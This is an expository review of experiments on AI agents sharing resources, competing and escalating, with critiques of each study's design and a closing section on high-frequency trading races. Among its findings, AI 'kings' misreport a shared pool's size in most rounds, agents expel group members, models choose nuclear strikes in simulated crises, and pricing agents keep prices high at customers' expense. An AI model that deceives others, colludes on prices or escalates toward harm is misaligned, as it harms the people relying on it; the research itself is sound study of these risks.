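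A rough calculation shows why patience makes such a difference. Suppose three households take all they need, and the fourth considers making up the whole shortfall by switching off 1.83 kWh every night. The researchers' scoring counts a kWh switched off as half as bad as a kWh bought from the grid, so this is as bad as buying 0.92 kWh a night. If the fourth household saves nothing, the reserve is empty by about the fourteenth night, and the household then has to buy 2.75 kWh every night. At a discount factor of 0.95, a permanent loss that begins 13 nights from now counts about half as much as one that begins tonight, so this is as bad as buying 1.41 kWh a night starting tonight. That is more than 0.92, so the household gains by saving even if nobody else does. At 0.90, the later loss is only as bad as buying 0.70 kWh a night, so the household is worse off if it saves alone.

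However, the households in the researchers' calculation follow one fixed policy. A household that switches nothing off at the start can't switch anything off later, and must buy from the grid once the reserve is empty. The agents could change their behaviour, and evidently did. Grok's groups bought 28 kWh from the grid, but would have bought about 110 kWh if they had kept up their consumption after the reserve ran out.

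This flexibility makes an empty reserve less harmful. A household that responds by switching off 2.75 kWh loses 1.38 a night instead of 2.75, and at a discount factor of 0.95 the delayed loss counts as 0.71. That is less than the 0.92 the household would lose by saving the reserve on its own. If all four households shared the saving, each would lose only 0.23, so all would be better off. On these figures, even patient, selfish households might let the reserve run down if they expected no help from the others, which is the ordinary tragedy of the commons. The experiment gives good evidence that the depletion was avoidable, but weaker evidence that the agents did worse than rationally selfish agents would have.

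The agents may also have misunderstood how the reserve refilled. Their instructions described "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". An agent could reasonably infer that an emptier reserve refills faster, but below half full, it refills more slowly as it empties. The instructions also omitted that inflow stops when the reserve is empty. Each agent saw the expected inflow for the current round but had no record of earlier rounds, so it couldn't notice that the figure was falling.

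Misunderstanding explains the results of one further condition better than impatience does. The researchers made the reserve refill quickly but also raised the households' need, so that it stayed at 1.2 times peak renewal. Self-interested households with a discount factor of 0.90 would then have had a gap of only 0.193, but the models' gaps were between 0.630 and 0.717. That degree of impatience, which seemed to explain the main results, would have caused far less depletion here.

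The agents might also have expected the run to end soon, since nobody had told them how long it would last. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues think this is less likely to be the main cause, because the heavy requests began early. They acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between limited planning, a poor understanding of how the resource renews, and a failure to coordinate.

The results also cover only groups of four identical agents with one set of instructions. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small, low-cost models, and most runs used a low level of reasoning. The agents were not allowed to talk to each other, although talking had helped most in the laboratory games with people and had also reduced overuse in GovSim. Researchers could test some of the rival explanations cheaply by repeating the scarce conditions with a correct description of the inflow and a record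 of past reserve levels. If the agents still emptied the reserve, repeating the test and letting them talk could show whether they had been unwilling to save without a promise from the others.

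## Group size, selection, learning and rules among AI agents

### Strategies written in advance

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated hundreds of people sending AI assistants to use the same resource, and switching to whatever assistant was earning more for somebody else. Experiments with four or five agents can't show what happens then. The researchers had three small models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) describe strategies for a 20-round game in words and then turn them into computer code. Half of the instructions asked for a collective strategy, using that word or a synonym such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. The code then played without any further calls to the model, which made groups of up to 256 players affordable.

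In the common-pool game, each player chooses between restrained and intensive harvesting. With n players, a restrained player takes 1/(2n) of the stock and an intensive one takes twice as much. If everyone is restrained, half the stock remains, and it grows back to its full size by the next round. If everyone harvests intensively, nothing remains and nobody earns anything again. Players learn how many others were restrained in the last round, but not which ones, and they can't talk to each other.

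Suppose three players in a group of four are always restrained and the fourth never is. Under these rules, the fourth earns only about 15 per cent more over 20 rounds than it would with restraint, because its overuse shrinks the stock it depends on. In a group of 64 where everyone else is restrained, the same behaviour earns 97 per cent more, since one player barely affects the stock. Even a selfish player therefore gives up little by holding back in a small group.

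Willis and colleagues also used a public goods game, in which each player either keeps one unit or puts it into a pot that is doubled and shared equally. A player gets back half a unit from their own contribution in a group of four, but only 0.03 of a unit in a group of 64. In their third game, about collective risk, everyone receives two units if at least half of the players give up one unit each.

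### Copying whoever earned more

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In every generation, the users' assistants played four games in random groups. Each user then looked at one other user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). Here d is how much more the other user earned, as a fraction of the possible range, and β, the selection strength, determines how much earnings affect copying.

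In the main setting, β = 1, a user copies an equally successful peer 50 per cent of the time. If the peer's earnings are higher by half the possible range, the user copies them 62 per cent of the time. This second figure rises to 88 per cent with β = 4 and falls to 53 per cent with β = 0.25. The table shows welfare after 2,000 generations, measured as the group's total earnings on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible total) to 100 (the highest).

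| Game and group size | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool, 4 players | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| Common pool, 64 players | 24% | 15% | 8% |
| Public goods, 4 players | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| Public goods, 64 players | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| Collective risk, 4 players | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| Collective risk, 64 players | 26% | 23% | 24% |

Large groups did badly in all three games. Their scores for collective risk are misleadingly high, because the worst possible outcome in that game is for just under half of the players to contribute and miss the target. A group of 64 in which nobody ever contributed would score 24 per cent, about the same as the simulated groups.

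Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation through group selection. If half of all users have collective strategies, a collective user in a group of four has a one-in-eight chance that the other three are also collective. Groups made up entirely of collective users earn a lot, so other users copy their members. In a group of 64, the chance that the other 63 are all collective is practically zero.

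But one of the paper's checks casts doubt on this explanation. When each assistant played 16 games per generation instead of four, lucky groupings should have mattered less, yet welfare in groups of four fell by only a point or two. Incentives probably explain more, since a selfish player gains much less from overuse in a small group.

The winners in the common-pool game support this reading. In groups of four, copying favoured Gemini's strategies, which kept the resource in good condition even when Gemini had written them to be selfish. With β = 4, only 12 per cent of users still had collective strategies, but welfare was 94 per cent. The small groups could preserve the resource without altruistic members because selection spread Gemini's selfish strategies, which happened to be restrained. In groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reached only about half of the possible welfare even when all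 of them were collective.

The simulated users cared only about earnings, had no brand loyalty and could switch easily. Their assistants couldn't make agreements or identify an offender. Willis and colleagues present the results as a sign of which outcomes competition favours, not as a forecast.

### Seven agents and a fixed capacity

Learning and diversity can also affect how a group uses a resource. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to request access to a resource with room for C of them, with C ranging from 1 to 6. The agents ran on old and very small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If there was room for every agent that requested access in a round, those agents each gained a point and the agents that held back each lost one. If there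 was not enough room, the scoring was reversed.

Each model was given the number of agents that had requested access in recent rounds and predicted the next number. Separate code then calculated the probability, x, that demand would fit within capacity. An agent with disposition p requested access with probability px + (1 − p)(1 − x). An agent with p = 1 follows the forecast, one with p = 0 does the opposite, and one with p = 0.5 requests access half the time, whatever the forecast. In the versions with learning, agents adjusted p according to their results.

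Johnson reports that diverse models and learning increased overload when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, and reduced it when there was room for more. Adding a mechanism that sorted agents into groups, which he calls tribes, weakened both effects. With 15 agents, the mechanism cut overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40 per cent of them, and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67 per cent.

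These populations do not differ in intelligence in any ordinary sense. In the simplest, each agent requests access with probability C/7, so average demand equals capacity. Johnson calculated this population's results instead of running a model. The other agents know neither the capacity nor how many agents there are. Capacity affects their decisions only through the code that interprets their forecasts, and nothing sets their average demand to match it.

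In the most complex versions, the agents' dispositions start evenly spaced from 0 to 1. If their forecasts agree, they at first request access half the time on average, whatever the capacity. Johnson notes that demand in the version with tribes stayed at around three or four agents even when capacity allowed more. We can therefore compare the simplest population with seven agents that toss fair coins.

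| Capacity | Overload if each requests with probability C/7 | Overload if each tosses a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Coin-flipping agents reproduce the main result. They do worse than the simplest population at capacities up to 3 and better from 4 upwards, the same crossover Johnson found. At a capacity of 1, his agents with tribes overloaded the resource 91.5 per cent of the time, close to the coin-flippers' 94. The crossover therefore mostly shows that agents who don't adjust their demand to capacity tend to overload the resource when capacity is low, and it provides little evidence about intelligence.

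Johnson also says that some individuals profit while the system fails, because one kind of agent won 84 per cent of rounds at a capacity of 1. But more than nine rounds in ten were overloaded, and an agent can win an overloaded round only by holding back. These agents therefore earned most of their points by staying away, which did not take the resource from anyone.

The experiment also measures overload, not depletion, since the full capacity is available again in every round.

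### The test on larger models

Johnson cites *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), which describes an experiment with larger commercial models, as evidence that his finding is not limited to tiny ones. The agents in this experiment were in groups of three or four, and they did know the capacity and the group size. With four agents and room for two, GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5 per cent of rounds. Smaller models from the same companies did so in 53.8 per cent, and four agents deciding by fair coin flips would do so in 31.25 per cent.

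The instructions told each agent to earn as many points as possible, not to prevent overload, so the coins are the wrong standard for judging how well the agents reasoned. If four players maximise their own points and all randomise in the same way, in equilibrium each requests access 65 per cent of the time. This overloads the resource in 57 per cent of rounds, so the smaller models did about as well as self-interested players would.

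The larger models did worse than that, but their size may not be the reason. Mori and Johnson gave the agents personalities, and acknowledge that these and other conditions differed between the runs they compared. In groups of three large-model agents with room for one, overload ranged from 25 per cent when all were cautious to 89 per cent when all were optimists. They also give no margin of error for the comparison by size.

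Another of its results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5 per cent overload rate. With room for two, overload requires at least three of the four agents to request access, so the average agent must have contributed to overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. But Mori and Johnson put 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent, large-model runs in a category whose members averaged only 21 per cent. The two figures can't both be right unless they come from different runs.

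Mori and Johnson's explanation for overload is still worth taking seriously. Agents that reason alike tend to request access at the same time. When N agents' decisions have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of total demand is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be if they decided independently. For 100 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is almost 11 times as large, so a typical swing in demand is more than three times as large. Assistants across a city that run on the same model could overload a service this way even if each asked for little.

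### Bosses and kings

These agents all had equal rights to the resource, but real users often have unequal rights. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people. Four copies of one model share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left. The agents can't talk to each other.

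In the equal version, everyone chooses at the same time and can take up to 30 dollars. In the boss version, one player has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the other three took. In the king version, one player also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king alone sees the pool and tells the others how big it is, truthfully or not. Borah ran each version five times per model. The table gives averages for the six models in his main comparison.

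| Version | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| Four equals | 90% | 11.5 |
| Boss | 47% | 8.2 |
| King | 23% | 4.5 |
| King who reports the pool's size | 13% | 3.8 |

Five more models brought the total to eleven. Across all eleven, the share of runs that lasted fell by 35 per cent with a boss, 73 per cent with a king and 87 per cent with a king who reported the pool's size. Kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and most understated the pool, which would lead the others to take less.

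A king who empties the pool early also hurts himself. Suppose the other three take 15 dollars each, leaving 75. If the king also takes 15, the pool recovers fully and he earns 20 a round, or 240 over the game. If he takes all 75, he earns 25 that round and nothing afterwards. But in GPT-4o-mini's runs, the king took 96 per cent of what remained and the pool collapsed almost at once. GPT-4o's kings took little until the last round, when they no longer had any reason to hold back, and their pools lasted 12 rounds in every run.

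Understanding the rules was not enough to prevent this, since GPT-4o-mini answered every question correctly in a separate test on choosing a sustainable amount. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters, the results for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o hardly changed, so the titles weren't responsible either.

Human kings in the original experiment took 18.16 dollars on average. In their first round, GPT-4o's kings took 17.40 and GPT-4o-mini's took 72.60. The models had more reason for restraint because they had income from eleven more rounds to protect, while the people played only one round.

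### Rules the agents wrote themselves

Agents with equal votes might limit overuse by making rules. Rehm tested this with the lake where five agents each needed 7 tons of fish a month. After each harvest, the agents could discuss and propose laws written as short computer programs. Software tested each proposal and showed the agents its immediate effects. If a majority voted for a law, it applied from then on. Laws could cap catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or expel a member.

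With a full-sized lake, the share of runs that lasted 12 months without anyone starving rose from 52.5 to 75 per cent when agents could make laws. This is encouraging but uncertain. There were 40 runs of each kind, and after Rehm corrected for the number of his comparisons, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in five if law-making had no effect. When the lake could only just feed everyone over the whole run, the share was 5 per cent with or without law-making.

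In the harshest version, the lake shrank until it could sustain a catch of only 28 tons, enough for four agents but not five. No runs avoided starvation without law-making, and only 2.5 per cent did with it. The agents often saw what would save the rest of the group but would not vote for it. Across the three versions, proposals to expel an agent named in the preview made up 17 per cent of all bills, and 1.6 per cent of them passed, compared with 35 per cent of proposed catch limits.

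Rehm then took one law from these runs and changed when it would expel a member. Agents approved the law 8 per cent of the time when the preview named a member who would be expelled at once, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. Two-thirds of the voters in the second case mentioned the expulsion when they explained their votes, so most had not overlooked it.

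Other changes helped the agents more than the power to make laws did. Giving the group a treasury of 100 units at the start raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Letting the agents reason at greater length also raised the share to 27.5 per cent, but all eleven successful groups expelled members. When a single agent could enact laws on its own, the share was 15 per cent, too few successful runs to distinguish the result from chance.

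The extra reasoning and the treasury were equally effective at limiting starvation. But the groups that reasoned longer achieved this by expelling members, who bore the loss. So a rule that stops a group from depleting its resource can still leave somebody without access to it.

### Punishment and the wording of instructions

Punishing overuse creates a second dilemma, because whoever imposes a fine bears the whole cost of doing so while everyone benefits from the better behaviour. SanctSim, a simulation that David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues presented in 2025, lets language models in a public goods game choose whether to take part in this kind of punishment. According to Borah, models built for reasoning opted out of punishing and contributed less than other models, which lowered both their own earnings and the group's.

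This seems to conflict with Rehm's finding that longer reasoning helped, but the situations differ. An agent in SanctSim saves money by leaving punishment to others. In Rehm's lake, a law binds everyone once it passes, so no agent has to pay to enforce it alone. Better reasoning may make an agent both quicker to avoid a private cost and better at designing a rule that makes that cost unnecessary.

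Small changes in wording can affect agents' choices as much as the rules do. In another test on the shrinking lake, Rehm asked agents to vote on a law that would expel them. Without an added message, 34 per cent approved. Adding one sentence about duty to the community raised approval to 91 per cent, while one about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 per cent.

Montero-Porras and colleagues found that a number already filled in on a form can change how much a model takes. They gave seven models the four-player token game with a suggested amount of 0, 11, 18, 23, 26 or 30 tokens, and worded each suggestion in four ways. The models made a single choice without reasoning first. The researchers measured how much more likely each model was to choose the suggested amount than it had been without a suggestion.

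On average, the models' choices shifted toward every suggested amount, including 26, which no theory of the game recommends. The shift was smaller when the sentence included "select whatever number you prefer" and larger when it said that "the system suggests" the amount. The same model could follow a suggestion closely in one wording and almost ignore it in another.

If all four players accepted a suggestion to take 11 tokens, they would take 44 in total, close to the best total of 46. If all accepted a suggestion of 26, they would take 104, and each would lose 7.8. The form's designer could influence whether a group of agents overuses a resource, without changing the models or their incentives.

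### Which human safeguards carry over

Keeping groups small protected the resource more clearly among Willis and colleagues' agents than among people. Field studies of irrigation found no link between a system's size and its performance, but the farmers could talk, recognise one another and appoint guards, which the simulated agents could not. Group size may therefore matter most when such safeguards are missing, as they often would be among anonymous assistants that belong to strangers.

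Conversation had the best record of reducing overuse in laboratory games with people, and it also reduced overuse in GovSim. Willis and colleagues, Johnson, and Borah did not let their agents talk, so the failures they observed don't show that agents would overuse a resource if they could negotiate. Rehm's agents could talk in every version, yet most groups still failed when the lake could not feed everyone.

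Agents did not reliably protect the resource even when they expected to keep sharing it. Many of the kings in Borah's game destroyed a pool that would have kept yielding returns for another eleven rounds. Seeing what others take did not reliably help either. A boss sees every other agent's choice before making its own, and pools with a boss collapsed more often than pools shared by equals. In the communities that Ostrom studied, the people who monitored the resource were accountable to its users, whereas the boss in Borah's game was accountable to nobody.

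The evidence on sanctions is weaker for AI agents than for people, and SanctSim suggests that some models would leave punishment to others. Giving agents the right to make rules looks more promising. Rehm's agents did better with that right while the lake could feed them all, although the gain was statistically uncertain. They agreed on catch limits far more readily than on who should leave. This fits Ostrom's warning about waiting until a resource is nearly gone. Once there isn't enough for everyone, a rule may have to decide who goes without, rather than just limit what each member takes.

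## AI agents that compete or arm against each other

### Programs that evolve to beat their predecessors

AI agents can also try to defeat one another directly, instead of drawing on a shared resource. A simple setting for this is Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer with 8,000 memory cells. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, so it can destroy an opponent by planting an instruction that makes the opponent crash.

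Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini to breed warriors. Their procedure, developed at MIT and the company Sakana AI, works as follows:

1. The procedure starts with one warrior, which becomes the first opponent.
2. The language model rewrites existing programs to try to improve them. Each new version fights all the earlier champions at once.
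3. Software sorts the versions by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best of each type. This preserves unusual programs that might lead to better ones.
4. After many rewrites, the best version becomes the round's champion. It joins the opponents for the next round and never changes again.

The researchers ran this procedure starting from 96 human-written warriors and tested the champions in duels against 317 human-written warriors. Champions from later rounds beat or drew with a consistently larger share of them. In a separate test, programs bred against only one opponent beat or drew with 27.9 per cent of human-written warriors on average. One champion from the full procedure, which the researchers chose as an example, beat or drew with 84.5 per cent.

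The champions of the 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, increasingly doing well and badly against the same opponents, although their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to mammals and insects evolving eyes separately. The effect is weak and appears only when they pool many runs. Part of it may arise because all the runs used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, if their programs drifted from varied human designs towards the kinds that model tends to write.

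The champions improved when measured against human-written warriors, which never change. But they would gain nothing from this against equally improved rivals, because the surviving warriors share a fixed number of points at every moment of a battle. Two equally good programs therefore earn the same on average, whether both are crude or both are refined. Red Queen dynamics can thus produce better designs without changing the rivals' relative positions.

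The improvement depended partly on keeping old rivals as opponents. When each new warrior trained only against the previous champion, the champions often formed loops in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Training against the full history of champions cut the number of these loops by 77 per cent. Rivals in such a loop could keep putting effort into new designs without getting better overall.

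Kumar and colleagues did not measure waste. Warriors lose nothing by attacking, and the memory is restored before each battle. To measure waste, researchers would have to compare the computing used to breed each champion with the value of winning, and count any benefit outside the game. Kumar and colleagues suggest that similar methods could find weaknesses in software before attackers do, which would make some of the effort useful even if no competitor got ahead.

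### Simulated diplomacy and nuclear crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of eight simulated countries for 14 days. The agents chose from 27 actions, including trade agreements, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. All five models tested escalated early on, though nuclear use was rare. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), arms races developed even when the starting conditions were neutral.

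These models included GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old. Newer models may behave differently, but according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), researchers cannot verify whether an advanced model's decisions would lead to catastrophic escalation.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models had 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each turn, the two sides simultaneously forecast each other's moves, announced their intentions and chose their actions, which did not have to match what they had announced. The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation.

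| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or posturing | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides when it faced its own copy, so 7 per cent is a single case. That was the only case in which a model deliberately chose all-out war. GPT-5.2's two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing an action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a large nuclear campaign in the other.

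Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, including threats. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing.

Rivera and colleagues found sudden escalation with no reliable pattern, whereas the models in Payne's games behaved more consistently within each setting. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its games. A model that looks restrained in one test may therefore be aggressive in another. But the deadlines came with particular stories, such as a government fighting for survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story.

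The rules and instructions probably encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, and a side could win outright with a nuclear strike. In some scenarios, backing down risked losing allies, and in others the instructions said that an opportunity might not come again. The models repeated this reasoning, which Payne treats as support for theories about rising and declining powers, but they may only have been using the information in their instructions. A briefing that described one of the leaders as unpredictable may also have contributed to Gemini's erratic play.

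*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) also found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running the same prompt again, can change a model's decisions. Some models recommended nuclear strikes far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reduces the security dilemma to a choice between attacking and doing nothing, with any attack ending the game. War often broke out early, even when the agents could exchange public messages. But the agents could not buy defences, so the game can't show whether they would have chosen purely defensive weapons.

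Escalation scores also do not show whether an arms race would level off. To estimate Richardson's reaction term, researchers could set one country's military budget at a different level in each run and record how much its neighbour's spending changed. They would also need to vary the burden of arms to see how strongly it held spending back.

### Contests and all-pay auctions

Waste is easier to measure in a contest with a prize of known value, such as a Tullock contest or an all-pay auction. But the review *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, May 2026) found no published study comparing language models with people in either, and none seems to have appeared since.

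The closest experiments do not fill this gap. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) tested language models in a war of attrition, where each side spends resources to hold out until one gives up. It compared their strategies with the equilibrium and measured their combined welfare, but did not compare their spending with people's. In *Not Yet* (2026), people beat language models at Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide their forces between battlefields. This game tests how well players allocate their forces, but it does not test whether they spend too much in total.

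Better evidence on overspending comes from an auction in which people faced smaller neural networks instead of language models. Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, had 1,395 people bid against one another or against networks trained on the bids of 206 earlier human pairs. The bidders competed for 100 points by raising the price in steps of 5, and both paid their final bids. Over 30 rounds, the median pair's closing price averaged 50 points, so the two bidders together spent 95 points if the loser stopped one step behind. In 14.2 per cent of pairs, the closing price alone averaged more than the prize.

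Facing a program rather than a person lowered the median price by 9.3 points. But both sides finished with a profit in only 5.1 per cent of these pairs, compared with 14.9 per cent of human pairs. Some people took turns winning at low prices, a pattern the programs had encountered too rarely to learn.

Telling people that their opponent was or might be human raised the median price by 6.7 points, while telling them that it might be a machine trained to play optimally lowered it by 8.8. Both effects held whichever opponent people actually faced. They also did not depend on people believing that the opponent was human, since most guessed that they had faced an AI.

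Language models may lack the sunk-cost bias that leads people to overspend. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B would be more likely to continue a failing project after investing in it. Past investment had practically no effect on the model, whereas it makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue.

Bidders in Ferraz and Houf's auction could still escalate even if they ignored past spending. Suppose a bidder has bid 95 points and is behind a rival who has bid 100. The bidder will lose the 95 points whatever happens, but raising the bid to 105 adds only 10 points and might win the 100-point prize. The rival then faces the same choice. Each raise can make sense by itself even though both bidders end up bidding more than the prize is worth.

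Teo predicts that language models will play close to the textbook solution in well-known games, because that solution is in their training data. This might keep them from spending more than the textbook solution, as people do, but even players who follow that solution in Tullock's contest waste much of the prize's value competing for it.

### Price wars

There are many more experiments on pricing. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) uses a score that compares sellers' average profit with two benchmarks:

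(actual profit − equilibrium profit) / (monopoly profit − equilibrium profit)

A score of 0 means the sellers earn the equilibrium profit, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopoly would. A negative score means destructive competition has pushed profits below the equilibrium.

Language models often keep prices high. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), small models with no extra training charged more than the equilibrium price in two markets with two sellers each. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) found high prices when two models chose how much to produce. When one model instead competed against a program that always made the most profitable response, prices stayed close to the equilibrium.

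Price wars occur, but adding sellers does not always make them worse. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) describes a market in which two agents kept undercutting each other and took 61 and 34 per cent of the profit, leaving a third with very little. In another run, four agents of the same type as those two settled on the highest permitted price and split the profit equally.

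Some agents bid so low that they would earn nothing by winning. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) recorded 1,756 bids by Claude Opus 4.7 that only covered its costs. In 32 per cent of them, its stated reasoning was that it was giving up, and in 45 per cent, that it was using cost as a floor to avoid losses.

Instructions may influence these results too. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a standard test with two versions of the instructions. One tells the agents to avoid anything that undermines profit, while the other mentions aggressive pricing and says that undercutting a competitor can increase sales.

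Pricing experiments are poor evidence about waste because much of what sellers lose in a price war goes to their customers, as in the example of the two bakeries. Agents that keep prices high gain at the customers' expense.

### Measuring waste among AI agents

To measure waste directly, an experiment would have to record the rivals' total effort divided by the prize's value, which Deng and colleagues call the rent dissipation rate. Comparing this rate with the equilibrium in Tullock's model, and with the rate among people in the same contest, would show whether the agents put in too much effort.

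Researchers would need to vary the number of rivals and their ability separately. Improving every agent's use of money by the same proportion should not change spending, because their relative chances stay the same. But if better agents also make the outcome depend more on effort, waste should rise. In Tullock's model, raising the exponent r from 1 to 2 increases two rivals' combined equilibrium spending from half the prize to all of it. Matching strong agents with weak ones should reduce spending.

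More capable agents might also be better at agreeing to limit their spending, so each test should run with and without a chance to negotiate. Another test could offer a worthless prize to see whether agents told to maximise their earnings would still spend money to win it, as some people do.

### Simulated losses and real losses

In these experiments, only the people in Ferraz and Houf's auction, who could earn real bonuses, had anything to lose. This seriously limits studies of people, who may be more careful with their own money. It matters less for AI agents in one respect, because an agent in real use also spends somebody else's money. If its instructions and information are the same, it may choose much as it did in the simulation.

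But the owner may respond differently. A company that loses money on a bidding agent can limit its budget, change its instructions or switch it off, or it might raise the budget because a competitor has done so. These decisions could affect total waste more than the agent's choice in any single round, so a simulation has to include them to show how a contest would develop.

Simulations are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for estimating losses. A researcher can change a deadline, an instruction or the number of rivals and see whether the agents spend or escalate more. Payne's games also show that training did not reliably stop these models from choosing nuclear weapons in a simulated crisis. But the rates of nuclear use, between 64 and 86 per cent, are not estimates of how often the same models would recommend a strike to a real government, with different instructions and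 real cities at stake.

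## Measured waste among trading and blockchain bots

### Speed races in stock markets

Trading programs already compete for real money, and researchers can estimate the cost of this competition from exchange and blockchain records. One form is high-frequency trading, in which automated systems buy and sell within thousandths or millionths of a second. Some of this trading is arbitrage, which means profiting from price differences between places for the same asset or closely related ones.

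Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share at $10.01. Firms that keep standing offers to buy and sell are called market makers, and they earn the spread, the small difference between their buying and selling prices. News then raises the share's value to $10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and nine other firms send orders to buy at the old price. All ten saw the news at the same moment and have equally fast machines, but the exchange handles messages one at a time, so the market maker has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling in time. Otherwise it sells the share for four cents less than it is worth.

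Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argued that the design of exchanges creates the prize for being first, so faster machines can't remove it. If every firm doubled its speed, one message would still arrive first and the winner would still gain four cents a share. Budish and his colleagues studied price gaps between two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet the typical profit from exploiting one hardly changed. Meanwhile, firms paid for a straighter cable between the two cities and then for faster microwave links.

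Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price. The market maker usually has time to cancel. If it doesn't, the nine buyers must outbid one another, which pushes the price towards 10.05 dollars and leaves them little profit. Speed still helps when news arrives just before an auction closes, but a firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than its rivals has an advantage for only a thousandth of each interval.

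### What the races cost

Ordinary market data show who traded but leave out orders that arrived too late, so for years nobody could directly count the races between traders. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange concerning shares in 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. It counted a race when several participants acted on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

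Each of Britain's hundred largest companies had an average of 537 races a day in its shares, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next participant by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 per cent of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Winning a race was worth only about two pounds on average, but races made up 22 per cent of trading in these shares. Six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

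Other investors pay for the races because market makers widen their spreads to cover what they expect to lose. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about 53 pounds for every million pounds traded outside the races. They calculate that ending the races would cut investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent. Households saving for retirement would barely notice the difference, but it matters to large investors. Automation has also made trading much cheaper than it was on trading floors staffed by people, so the races offset only part of what investors have gained.

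The researchers estimate that races in stock markets worldwide are worth about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. They extrapolated from nine weeks of trading in London, and one of them had proposed the remedy whose benefits they were estimating. The estimate also measures the prize, not how much firms waste competing for it. Measuring the waste would require knowing what they spend on cables, specialised chips and engineers solely to beat one another. Six equal firms competing in Tullock's raffle would spend five-sixths of the prize, but real trading firms are unequal, and a slight speed advantage matters more than it would in a raffle. Investors bear the cost of wider spreads whether the firms keep the money as profit or spend it on speed.

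### Trials of batch auctions

*Experiments in high-frequency trading* (2019) describes a laboratory market where traders could pay for a faster connection to the exchange. Traders spent less on speed and traded less predatorily under batch auctions than under continuous trading, and transaction costs were lower.

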